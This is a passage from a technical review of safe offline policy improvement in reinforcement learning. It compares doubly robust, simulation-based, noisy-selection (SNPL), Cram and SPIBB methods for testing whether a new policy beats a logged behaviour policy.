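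The estimate is unbiased if the logged probabilities are correct and neither the policy nor the model depends on the safety data. The policy and the model may depend on each other, so the company can fit both to the candidate data and keep the whole safety set for the test.

A t bound can be unreliable even when the estimates are unbiased. For example, the policy that copied one lucky user's ten offers is really worth 0.5. Suppose each user's reward comes only at the last visit, and the model predicts a total of 0.6 for this policy at every step. In 92% of data sets, none of the 80 safety users saw the same ten offers. Every user's estimate is then exactly 0.6, so the standard deviation is zero and the t bound is 0.6. The bound therefore exceeds the policy's true value in at least 92% of data sets, when it should do so in at most 5%.

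Ordinary importance sampling would give 0 here and reject the policy. The doubly robust estimate fills in the missing data with the model's predictions. Requiring a minimum effective sample size would catch this case, because every safety user has zero weight.

### Why bolder rules won in mountain car

Jiang and Li tested their estimator as part of a search for safe improvements. The behaviour policy chose among three actions at random for 100 steps. They put 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the trajectories into the candidate data, fitted a model to them, and computed the best policy according to that model. They then mixed each of these policies with the behaviour policy in ten different proportions, which gave 40 candidates. Each candidate got the score

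estimate − C × standard error

computed from the trajectories not used to find it. The algorithm chose the candidate with the highest score, or kept the behaviour policy if no score exceeded that policy's value. The doubly robust version reused the candidate data for its model.

The doubly robust version improved the policy much more than the importance sampling version did, mainly because importance sampling could not accept policies far from the behaviour policy. Both versions did best with no safety margin (C = 0).

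This happened because nearly all the candidates were improvements, except when data were very scarce, so a margin could only delay their adoption. Jiang and Li therefore ran a second experiment that searched for the worst policy instead of the best. In that experiment, smaller values of C led to more harmful choices. With 5,000 trajectories and the same C, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling.

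The experiment provides stronger evidence for the estimator than for the selection rule. Picking the highest of 40 scores reintroduces the optimistic bias that a single safety test avoids, so even a C of 1.645 would not guarantee a 5% error rate.

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) give a clearer example of good candidates that failed because of the estimator in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*. In each of ten rounds, they collected 300 mountain-car trajectories, used 20 to improve a policy and tested it on the other 280 with a 95% bootstrap bound. Two of their three learning methods produced policies better than the behaviour policy. The bound never showed this with self-normalised importance sampling, but it did with a model of the environment or a self-normalised version of the doubly robust estimator. For one learning method, the latter two bounds both exceeded the behaviour policy's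 value in the fourth round.

The importance weights were unreliable because the learned policies had moved far from the behaviour policy, which Radi and colleagues had to estimate from the data. But they did not test how often the sharper bounds would approve a bad policy. They point out that a purely model-based estimate can converge to the wrong value no matter how much data it gets.

### Simulated trajectories

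Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, add simulated trajectories to the real ones. Their main method, DR-PPI, works as follows:

1. Split the real trajectories into two halves and train a simulator on the first.
2. Run the new policy in the simulator many times and average the returns.
3. For each real trajectory in the second half, compute the weighted return and subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state.
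4. Add the average of these differences to the simulated average.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The interval is the final estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because step 4 corrects its average error. The method does assume that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, the weights are bounded, and there are enough real and simulated trajectories for a normal approximation.

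The table gives the widths of 95% intervals on four problems. The potassium data are hospital records in which the new policy gives higher doses. The last column simply pools real and simulated trajectories.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling, normal | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 55 (misses) |
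| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 0.008 (misses) |
| Simulated running robot | 1,976 | 282 | 272 | 282 | 152 (misses) |
| Potassium treatment | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.008 (misses) |

Pooling is dangerous because it can make a bad policy look safe. In the sepsis simulator, it put the policy's value between −0.002 and 0.006, far above its true value, so a safety test based on that interval would have approved the policy with high confidence.

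DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repetitions, but they were much narrower than those from importance sampling only in the sepsis simulator. According to Mandyam and colleagues' variance formula, the simulations can remove only the variation that comes from different starting states, because DR-PPI subtracts an unweighted simulated return from a weighted real one. A very large weight therefore adds as much variance as it would without the simulations. Jiang and Li's estimator instead multiplies the prediction by the same weight as the real reward, which cancels much of the noise. In the potassium data, the DR-PPI interval's lower bound was 0.29, so a hospital that required at least 0.5 would have rejected a policy whose value was 0.746.

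A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a single starting state, such as one type of patient. It compares real and simulated returns from the same starting state, reweights the differences, and takes the interval from their spread. It pools data from nearby states, assuming that similar states lead to similar decisions and outcomes. Its coverage was between 92% and 98%. The interval was 0.13 wide for the potassium data but 5,532 wide for inventory control, where the true value was −413.

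With few real trajectories, 60 for inventory control and 200 for sepsis, both methods mostly kept the requested coverage. Errors in the estimated action probabilities lowered coverage more. In inventory control, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. DR-PPI's coverage fell to 82% when the estimates for most actions were off by 0.02, and to 72% when they were off by 0.03. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.02 per step can change a weight more than fiftyfold. Hospital records rarely contain the doctors' action probabilities, so the assumption that these are known matters most in medicine.

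Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever of DR-PPI and bootstrapped importance sampling gives the narrower interval. But an interval can be narrow because the sample happened to miss the unusual trajectories, and picking between two 95% intervals can nearly double the error rate.

### Regenerating the data from a model

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates a new policy's value without weighting whole trajectories. The method builds a model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state and recording the rewards, then calculates the new policy's value from that model. It then generates new data sets of the original size by running the behaviour policy in the model, and recalculates the value from each one. The spread of these values gives the interval.

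The method can join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another if they pass through the same state at the same step. It can also use fragments of trajectories. This works only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next and the log covers every action the new policy might take. The guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows.

The assumption about states can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If every visit in the ten-visit example is alike, the site can estimate the acceptance rate of offer A from all visits at which it showed A. About 13 users are then enough for the average bound to reach 0.5, compared with 106,000 for ordinary importance sampling.

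But suppose users tire of A, accepting it 80% of the time after seeing B and 40% after seeing A. Its average acceptance rate in the log is still about 60%, but a policy that always shows A would get little more than 40%. If the state leaves out the previous offer, more data will narrow the model's estimate around the wrong value, and eventually a 95% bound will be too high nearly every time.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a bootstrap that resamples whole trajectories, using the same table-based estimate for both. One test problem had two states and ten steps. In the other, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 50 points if it falls. The table gives the coverage and average width of nominal 95% intervals.

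| Problem | Trajectories | Model-based bootstrap | Whole-trajectory bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 50 | 89%, width 2.13 | 91%, width 2.98 |
| Two states | 100 | 93%, width 1.36 | 92%, width 1.53 |
| Two states | 1,000 | 95%, width 0.39 | 95%, width 0.39 |
| Cliff | 50 | 72%, width 687 | 93%, width 944 |
| Cliff | 100 | 86%, width 96 | 99%, width 67 |
| Cliff | 200 | 88%, width 5.6 | 94%, width 5.6 |
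| Cliff | 500 | 95%, width 3.5 | 93%, width 3.5 |

With 50 trajectories in the two-state problem, the new intervals were 28% narrower for about the same coverage. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three points mean little. In the cliff problem, the intervals missed the true value 28% of the time, even though the simulated world satisfied the assumption about states exactly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two policies. A likely mechanism is that a move seen only once has only one possible outcome in the estimated model, so the regenerated data vary too little.

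### What a sharper bound lets through

A safety test uses only the lower end of an interval. If half of the misses in the cliff problem were on the high side, the lower end would be above the true value in 14% of data sets instead of the intended 2.5%.

The more a search overfits, the riskier it is to use a sharper bound whose assumptions might be false, because fewer of the candidates are good. Suppose a cautious bound approves 50% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, while a sharper bound with a false assumption approves 80% and 14%. If half of 100 candidates are good, the cautious bound approves 25 good policies and 2.5 bad ones on average, and the sharper bound approves 40 and 7, which might be acceptable for a website but not for a hospital. If the search overfits and only ten of the 100 are good, the cautious bound approves 5 good policies and 4.5 bad ones, while the sharper bound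 approves 8 and 12.6.

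## Learning and testing on the same data in text-message targeting

A safety test is also more precise if it uses all the records. Splitting them 50/50 between search and testing makes the test's margin 1.41 times as wide. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) propose safe noisy policy learning, which searches for a policy and tests it on the same records. They tried it on data from a large technology company that wanted to choose which users to text.

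### Small effects and many policies

In this kind of experiment, the effects are small compared with the noise. Cho and colleagues measure the signal as the gap between a policy's estimated value and the level it must reach, divided by the standard error of the estimate. For the weakest policies in their data, this ratio was about 0.008 with 13,000 records. If that were the true ratio, it would take about 42,000 times as many records for a 95% bound to reach the required level on average. No method can confirm such a policy with 13,000 records, so a search has to find stronger ones.

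Splitting the data makes this harder because the two parts rank the policies differently. In one run with 500 records, the policy that looked safe on the learning half fell outside the safe range on the other half. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) had already described the problem for policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. They kept the split but tested several cutoffs together on the test data, with bounds wide enough to cover all of them. They also estimated the difference between the new and old policies directly, so people whom both policies treat alike add no noise. On synthetic data and data from a French job-counselling programme, their method found improvements more often than existing methods.

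The other standard solution is to test every policy on all the data at a stricter error rate, as in the insulin experiment with its 27 ranges. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The text-message problem had 2,949 policies and two requirements for each, so a permitted rate of 10% becomes 0.0017% per test. The margin grows from the 1.64 standard errors needed for one policy to 4.15. Most of the extra margin protects against errors about policies that the search would never have returned.

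### Why a nearly random choice can be tested on the same data

Suppose two new policies are both just below the required level, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, independently of the other. If a site picks whichever policy looks better and tests it on the same data, it will approve a bad policy 9.75% of the time. If it picks by coin toss instead, the rate is 5%, because the choice does not depend on the data.

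Now suppose the site picks the better-looking policy with probability 0.55 and otherwise picks the other. Both policies would pass in 0.25% of data sets, and the site then errs whichever it picks. In another 9.5% of data sets, only the better-looking policy would pass, so the site errs only if it picks that one, which it does 55% of the time. The total error rate is 0.25% + 0.55 × 9.5% ≈ 5.5%.

A shorter argument gives the same limit. Whatever the data, each policy is at most 1.1 times as likely to be picked as it would be with a fair coin, so the error rate is at most 1.1 × 5%. Testing at 4.5% lowers this limit to about 5%. If the site always picks the better-looking policy, the factor is 2 and the site must test at 2.5%, which is the Bonferroni correction for two policies.

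Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, developed this idea into a general method. They add random noise to the scores before choosing the highest, then widen the confidence interval according to how strongly the choice still depends on the data. For the highest-scoring of 100 treatments, a Bonferroni-corrected 95% interval extends 3.48 standard errors on each side. One version of their method reduces this to 2.6, but it requires noise with a scale of 7.3 standard errors. The top score among 100 equal treatments is too high by only about 2.5 standard errors by luck alone, so with this much added noise, a better treatment must be far ahead of the others to be chosen reliably.

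Noisy selection can still be worthwhile. In a simulation with 50 observations and 50 to 200 possible predictors, Zrnic and Jordan found that it chose better predictors than data splitting did when the two methods gave intervals of about the same width.

### Stability in symbols

Let a(D) be the output of a selection procedure on data D. The procedure is ε-stable if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

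Pr( a(D) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( a(D′) ∈ E )

The probability comes only from the noise that the procedure adds. With ε = 0.01, changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 1%.

This is also the definition of differential privacy, which computer scientists developed so that organisations could publish statistics without revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. The same property rules out the kind of overfitting in the copied-sequence example, where the search would have chosen a different policy without one lucky user's record. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that analysts can use the output of a differentially private procedure in later analyses of the same data with a limited risk of overfitting. One aim of the paper was to let analysts reuse held-out data safely. Daedalus2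 reused its held-out data without this protection.

To correct the safety test, one has to know how much the choice could differ on a completely fresh data set, where all n records are new. Applying the definition n times gives a factor of e^(nε), which is far too large to be useful. For independent records there is a much smaller limit. If δ is the permitted error rate and u is a small part of it set aside, the test must use the stricter rate

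δ′ = (δ − u) × exp( −nε²/2 − ε × √(n × log(2/u)/2) )

Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1/√n. With 12,000 records, the crude factor e^(nε) would be about 57,000. The better formula lowers a permitted error rate of 10% to 8.1%, whatever the number of records.

### The search and the test

The user supplies a finite list of policies, one goal outcome to maximise and any number of guardrail outcomes to protect. For each guardrail j, the new policy must satisfy

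Vⱼ(new policy) ≥ (1 + wⱼ) × Vⱼ(existing policy)

where V is the policy's average outcome and w is zero or negative. A w of −0.1 tolerates a 10% drop. The chance that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks any guardrail must be at most δ. If the goal is also listed as a guardrail with w = 0, the new policy must not lower it either. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take the next policy on the list and compute a lower confidence bound for each guardrail from all the records. Keep the lowest of these bounds as the policy's score.
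2. Add random noise to the score and compare it with a threshold of zero that also has noise added. Shortlist the policy if its noisy score is higher.
3. Stop when the shortlist reaches a chosen size or the list ends.
4. Recompute the bounds for the shortlisted policies from the same records, without noise, at the stricter error rate δ′.
5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, keep the existing policy.

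The bounds in step 4 hold for all shortlisted policies at once, so the final choice in step 5 needs no further correction. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. The noise scale is proportional to the largest effect that one record can have on a score and to the maximum size of the shortlist, but it does not depend on how many policies the algorithm examines.

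### Two versions of the guarantee

The finite-sample version guarantees the error rate for any number of records. It uses ordinary importance sampling and the bound

estimate − s × √(2L/n) − 3RL/n

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted differences between the policies, R is (2 + w) divided by the lowest logging probability, and L = log(3N/(2δ′)). N is the number of shortlisted policies times the number of guardrails.

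The asymptotic version guarantees the error rate only as the number of records grows. It replaces importance sampling with a doubly robust estimate and assumes the estimates are roughly normal. It sets the margin by simulating correlated normal errors for all the shortlisted policies, which can make the margin narrower than a Bonferroni correction would.

Assuming normality greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose the weighted differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the logging probabilities are 1/2, and the shortlist contains ten policies with two guardrails each. With 1,000 records, the finite-sample margin for a guardrail with w = 0 is about 0.125, and the asymptotic margin is at most 0.042. With 12,000 records, the margins are about 0.022 and 0.012.

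### The text-message experiment

The data came from a randomised trial with about 1.2 million records, in which each user received one of two treatments with probability 1/2. Cho and colleagues used most of the records to build the list of 2,949 policies and kept about 13,000 for choosing and testing. The existing policy gave everyone the same treatment. The goal was user retention, and the guardrails required that retention not fall and that the cost of sending messages rise by no more than 50%.

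They drew samples of different sizes from the 13,000 records, with replacement, and ran each method on 300 samples per size. The permitted error rate was 10%, and the shortlist could hold up to ten policies. They compared safe noisy policy learning with a Bonferroni correction over the whole list and with three versions of the 2015 algorithm's approach, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for the search. The detection rate is the share of runs in which a method returned a new policy.

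| Version and sample size | Detection rate, new method | Detection rate, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample, 8,000 | About 0.8 | About 0.2 |
| Finite-sample, 12,000 | 0.993 | 0.34 |
| Asymptotic, 1,000 | About 0.9 | About 0.6 |

At 8,000 records, the improvement was about 300%. At 12,000 records, the average gain in retention was 150% above the best rival's. This average counts a run that keeps the existing policy as zero, so it mostly reflects how often each method returned a new policy. If the same rival led on both measures, the new method returned policies nearly three times as often, but their average gain was about 14% smaller. With 4,000 records and the asymptotic bounds, the Bonferroni method achieved the larger gain because it could choose from the entire list.

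Neither the new method nor the Bonferroni method ever returned a policy that broke a guardrail. Up to 44% of the policies returned by one splitting method broke a guardrail when it used the asymptotic bounds and 500 records or fewer. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the small samples. The 44% counts only runs that returned a new policy, but the guarantee covers all runs. If a method returned a new policy in 10% of runs and 44% of those policies broke a guardrail, its overall error rate would be 4.4%, within the permitted 10%.

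Cho and colleagues treated the policies' estimated values on all 13,000 records as their true values. The error rates therefore describe a simulated population made of those records. They do not show whether the chosen policies would raise retention among new users, which is especially uncertain for policies whose estimated effects are so small that they may be noise.

### Where the advantage comes from

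The new method's test uses all the data, which could give it a narrower margin and help it win. The table gives the margins for the asymptotic version, in standard errors computed from the full data set. The table divides the error rate equally among the tests, which slightly overstates the margins when the errors are correlated.

| Method | Policies tested | Share of data in the test | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
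| Split, 25% for the search | 1 | 75% | 1.90 |
| Split, 50% for the search | 1 | 50% | 2.33 |
| Split, 75% for the search | 1 | 25% | 3.29 |
| Safe noisy policy learning | 10 | 100% | 2.65 |
| Bonferroni over the whole list | 2,949 | 100% | 4.15 |

The new method has a wider margin than two of the three splits. Its advantage is that it tests ten policies and only one has to pass.

The noisy search probably contributed little. With the finite-sample settings and 12,000 records, the noise formulas give a scale of at least 29, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Raising a policy's score by a full point would increase its chance of being shortlisted by at most 3.5%. The search therefore shortlists about half the policies it examines, almost regardless of their scores, and usually stops within the first few dozen on the list. Cho and colleagues point out that the noise shrinks as the data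 grow, but reducing its scale to 0.1 with these settings would take about a billion records.

A nearly random shortlist can still work well if it is drawn from a good list. Cho and colleagues had used more than a million other records to build their list, and its policies roughly traced the best available trade-offs between retention and cost. Ten policies from such a list are likely to include one that the test can confirm. In effect, they had already made a large split before the experiment began. Testing ten policies drawn at random before looking at the 13,000 records would have been a useful comparison and would have needed no correction for stability. Cho and colleagues did not include one, nor did they compare the new method with their 2024 method of testing several candidates after a split.

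On synthetic data with stronger effects, safe noisy policy learning did worse than three of the four methods it was compared with. The list of policies was a simple grid of cutoffs, and each run had 1,000 records. With 2,500 policies, the new method returned a policy in 20% of runs, while the split that used a quarter of the data for the search did so in 51% and the Bonferroni method in 54%. With 500 policies, the rates were 19%, 47% and 63%. The split that used three quarters of the data for the search returned policies about as often as the new method, but its average gain was smaller. Cho and colleagues conclude that their settings suit large lists and weak signals, and plan to look for better settings in other cases.

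### The Cram method

*The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation* (Jia, Imai and Li, 2024) avoids a fixed split of the data without adding noise to the choice of policy. The method divides the data into batches and learns a series of policies, each from one more batch than the last. After each step, it uses the remaining batches to estimate how much better the latest policy is than the one before. Adding up these estimates gives an estimate of the final policy's advantage over the existing one.

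With 100 records in five batches, the method trains the first policy on 20 records and uses the other 80 to measure its advantage over the existing policy. It trains the second on 40 and uses the other 60 to measure its advantage over the first. It compares the third and fourth policies with the ones before them on the remaining 40 and 20 records. Each comparison uses only records that neither policy was trained on. The fifth policy is trained on all 100, which leaves no data to measure its advantage over the fourth, so the method treats that advantage as zero.

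This works if the policy makes its large changes early, while many records remain to measure them, and changes little after that. The proof requires the average change in treatment probability at step t to shrink faster than 1/t. A search that copies a few lucky users could fail this condition, since each new batch may bring new users to copy. Jia and colleagues' general remedy is to mix each new policy with the previous one, giving the new one less weight at later steps. They recommend letting the policy learn without this mixing on at least the first 80% of the data. The mixing weight α in the 2015 algorithm is similar, but it holds the policy close to the existing policy rather than to the previous one in the series.

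They tested the Cram method on 77 simulated problems, mostly comparing it with a split that used 80% of the data for learning and 20% for evaluation. Its standard errors were more than 40% smaller, and its policies were better because it used all the data for learning. Ignoring the last change to the policy made the estimates slightly too low, and returning the second-to-last policy removed this bias.

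The Cram method compares less favourably with the 2015 algorithm's split, which keeps 80% of the data for testing. For the same policy, that split would give half the standard error of the 80/20 split, which tests on only 20%. The Cram method's main advantage over the 2015 algorithm would then be a better search, because its final policy learns from five times as much data.

Jia and colleagues also applied the method to a trial of oestrogen treatment in 502 men with advanced prostate cancer. The treatment had no significant average effect on survival, so they looked for a policy that would give it only to patients who benefit. They compared each learned policy with giving everyone a placebo.

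| Method | Estimated gain in months of survival | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cram method | 7.8 | 4.4 | 0.5 to 15.0 |
| 80/20 split | 3.9 | 6.7 | −7.0 to 14.8 |

The lower end of a 90% interval is a 95% lower bound, so the Cram policy would narrowly pass a safety test that required some improvement at a 5% error rate, but would fail at 2.5%. The split result is based on about 100 patients and could change with a different random division.

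A company with one outcome could use the Cram interval as a safety test in this way, though the error rate is guaranteed only for large samples. Cho and colleagues object that the method handles one outcome and gives an interval, not a guarantee about several outcomes together. The Cram method also has to learn a new policy for every batch, while safe noisy policy learning goes through a ready-made list once. Cho and colleagues did not compare the two methods in their experiment. *Cramming Contextual Bandits for On-policy Statistical Evaluation* (Jia, Imai and Li, 2025) applies the Cram idea to algorithms that update their policy while collecting data, where it reduced standard errors by about 40% compared with methods that reweight the log.

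### From single decisions to trajectories

Safe noisy policy learning requires a finite list of policies, independent records of single decisions, and known logging probabilities that never fall below a fixed minimum. A company without a good list would have to build one from other data, as in the text-message experiment.

Long trajectories would increase the noise, because its scale grows with the largest possible importance weight. That weight was 2 in the text-message data but would be 1,024 with ten coin-flip decisions per user. The noise scale at 12,000 trajectories would then rise from at least 29 to about 15,000. The last term of the finite-sample bound would be about 3, so no policy could pass if returns lie between 0 and 1. A version for trajectories would need a different estimator or a limit on the weights.

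No one appears to have published a version of safe noisy policy learning for trajectories. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* protects several outcomes in multi-step problems, but it extends an older family of safe-improvement methods and does not rely on a stable choice.

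## Changing the behaviour policy only where data are plentiful

Safe noisy policy learning fails on long trajectories because it relies on importance weights. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, which avoids these weights by estimating a model of the environment from the log and scoring policies in that model. The new policy may differ from the behaviour policy only where the log contains enough examples. In the title, "baseline" means the behaviour policy, and "bootstrapping" means falling back on it, not resampling.

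### The rule

The user sets a minimum count N, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state across all trajectories.
2. Build a model from the observed frequencies of next states and the average rewards.
3. Use the model to calculate what each action is worth in each state if the current policy, at first the behaviour policy, makes all later choices.
4. In each state, keep the behaviour policy's probability for every action with a count below N. Give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
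5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the log contains 40 visits to a state with three actions, and N is 10.

| Action | Times logged | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Unrestricted search | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the two examples of C were lucky and its true value is 0.20, the unrestricted policy earns 0.20, the behaviour policy 0.44 and SPIBB 0.53. If the true value of C is 0.90, SPIBB earns only 0.57 and misses most of the possible gain.

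A mixing weight limits changes equally in every state, but SPIBB sets no limit where data are plentiful. SPIBB is stricter than the eligible-actions rule, which allows a treatment once one similar patient has received it.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely logged action but not raise it. If C's estimated value were 0.10, the variant would drop C and always choose B. The variant has no proven guarantee but did better in most of their experiments. They explain that the behaviour policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often poor.

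The rule also reduces overfitting in the earlier example, where a search copied one lucky user's ten offers. SPIBB needs no separate safety data, so it can learn from all 100 users. Suppose the state records every offer a user has seen, and N is 20. At the first visit, about 50 users saw each offer. At the second, about 25 users saw each offer after each possible first offer. At the third, the counts fall to about 12, which is below N, so SPIBB keeps the behaviour policy's coin flips from then on. It can therefore only pick the best of four groups of about 25 users. The estimated value of its policy averages about 0.60, compared with 1 for the copied sequence, although the true value of both policies is 0.5.

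### The guarantee and the count it requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the behaviour policy's, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × log(2 × S × A × 2ˢ / δ) ) − G

V is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, S the number of states (also the exponent of the 2) and A the number of actions. G is the improvement the model predicts. If G exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the behaviour policy with high probability. The proof covers every policy the rule allows, so the guarantee still holds for whichever one the search selects.

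The idea comes from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016), which seeks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the behaviour policy across all models that fit the data. That improvement cannot be negative, because the behaviour policy is itself an option. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Choosing the best policy in the estimated model is also safe if the log contains enough examples of every action in every state. However, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) points out that at least one action almost always has no examples in some state, even in very small problems. SPIBB needs enough examples only where it changes the policy.

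The required count is very large, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, S. This is because the formula allows for the possibility that an action leads to any of the S states, which adds a factor of 2ˢ inside the logarithm. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the growth to the logarithm of S by treating each transition as a series of two-way choices, in which the next state is either state 1 or another state, then, if not state 1, either state 2 or another, and so on. This changes the proof but not the algorithm or the data.

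The table applies both formulas to problems with four actions, returns of at most 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, and ignores any predicted improvement. Each figure is the number of examples needed, in each state, of every action whose probability SPIBB may change.

| States | Original formula | Two-way choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

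Wienhöft and colleagues also derived a tighter version, but it still needs over 10 million examples with 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice. Users therefore set N by hand, often between 5 and 100. With 25 states and N = 5, the first term of ζ is about 250, even though no return can exceed 1. The formula provides no useful guarantee at such counts, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments.

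The tighter formulas can still help in choosing N. Wienhöft and colleagues took a hand-set count, calculated its ζ, and found the smaller count that gives the same ζ under their formulas. In a gridworld, SPIBB with the smallest of these counts needed about half as much data to begin improving the policy.

### Gridworld and random problems

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The behaviour policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories and repeated the experiment 100,000 times, which let them measure the average result of the worst 1% of runs.

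An unrestricted search in the estimated model improved the policy on average, but it fairly often produced a disastrous one, sometimes even with very large logs. Even a large log may contain only one or two examples of actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. If those examples went well by chance, the model overrates the actions and the search favours them. This is the same overfitting as with importance weights, except that the error is in the model.

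With N = 5, the SPIBB variant stayed above 0.4 even in its worst 1% of runs. The version with the guarantee did slightly worse and was not quite safe with ten trajectories. With N = 20, both were safe and, on large logs, came close to the best policy.

Other cautious methods were harder to tune. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged actions. With a penalty setting of 0.003, it matched SPIBB on average but had some disastrous runs on small logs. At 0.002 it behaved like the unrestricted search, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal because the log contained few actions near the goal.

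Laroche and colleagues also compared SPIBB with a split-and-test method based on the 2015 algorithm. The split-and-test method was nearly safe, but cautious on small logs and well below the best policy on large ones. This is weak evidence against the 2015 algorithm itself, because their version differed from it. Their version learned one policy, mixed it with the behaviour policy in different proportions, and returned the mixture with the highest t bound on the held-out data. It therefore compared several candidates on the held-out data, which the 2015 algorithm avoids. They also set the permitted error rate to 90%, which gave the best compromise between safety and average performance. In their printed formula, this puts the "lower bound" about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate, so it rewards noisy estimates instead of penalising them.

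Laroche and colleagues then generated random problems with four actions per state and behaviour policies of varying quality. (The main text gives 50 states and the appendix 25.) The logs contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories. When the behaviour policy was only 10% of the way from random to optimal, the unrestricted search did better than SPIBB on small logs and was also safe, since almost any change was an improvement. When the behaviour policy was 90% of the way, only SPIBB was safe in the worst 1% of runs. They counted a policy as safe if it lost no more than half the behaviour policy's remaining distance to the optimum, so a drop from 90% to 85% was acceptable.

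SPIBB can also work with a neural network when states never repeat exactly. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained. They trained on 10,000 to 30,000 logged steps and ran 300 trials. A standard learner made the policy much worse, with the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB improved the average score when N was at least 1, and the worst 10% of runs when N was at least 8.

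### The dispute over long trajectories

In their work on SPIBB, Simão and colleagues raise two main objections to the 2015 approach. They argue that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the length of a trajectory, and that the normality assumption behind the t bound is false when there are few trajectories.

SPIBB's margin grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how many steps matter. Doubling this measure quadruples the required count, while doubling the number of visits squares the largest importance weight.

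This comparison assumes that longer trajectories do not require more states. If the state has to record every earlier offer, there are 1,023 states over ten visits and about a million over twenty, and the later ones rarely recur in the log. SPIBB then keeps the behaviour policy on most visits, which is safe but yields few improvements.

SPIBB's advantage therefore depends on merging histories into states without losing relevant information. If users tire of repeated offers, for example, the state must include the previous offer. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling does not depend on such a state model and that its guarantees hold even with infinitely many states.

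The objection to assuming normality is fair, and SPIBB's proof does not rely on that assumption. But this does not make SPIBB's guarantee stronger in practice, because at the counts people use, it allows a loss larger than any possible return.

A company can also search with SPIBB and then apply the 2015 test. The test would be precise if SPIBB changed only a few choices, because the importance ratio is 1 wherever the two policies agree. If SPIBB changed the policy at all ten visits, the test would again need about 100,000 trajectories to confirm a gain as large as the one in the earlier example.

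### Softer limits and unknown behaviour policies

A strict threshold can treat an action with 9 examples very differently from one with 10. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead gives each state a budget for change. Shifting probability to or from an action uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action.

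In the three-action example, suppose the uncertainty is 1 divided by the square root of the count and the budget is 0.1. The search could move 0.21 of the probability from A to B, or 0.11 from A to C. It would choose C, because the estimated gain is larger. If C's true value is 0.20, this lowers the policy's value by about 0.02. The budget limits the loss from an action whose value was overestimated by chance, but does not prevent it. In experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues, the method found better policies than earlier safe methods did, but Wienhöft and colleagues note that the proof relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

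SPIBB also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Simão and colleagues estimated them from how often each action appears in each state. They proved that this adds to the margin a term that shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, and found little loss of performance on random problems. A later team found a larger loss in a different gridworld and proposed a method that learns a policy without these probabilities.

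### Decision Points

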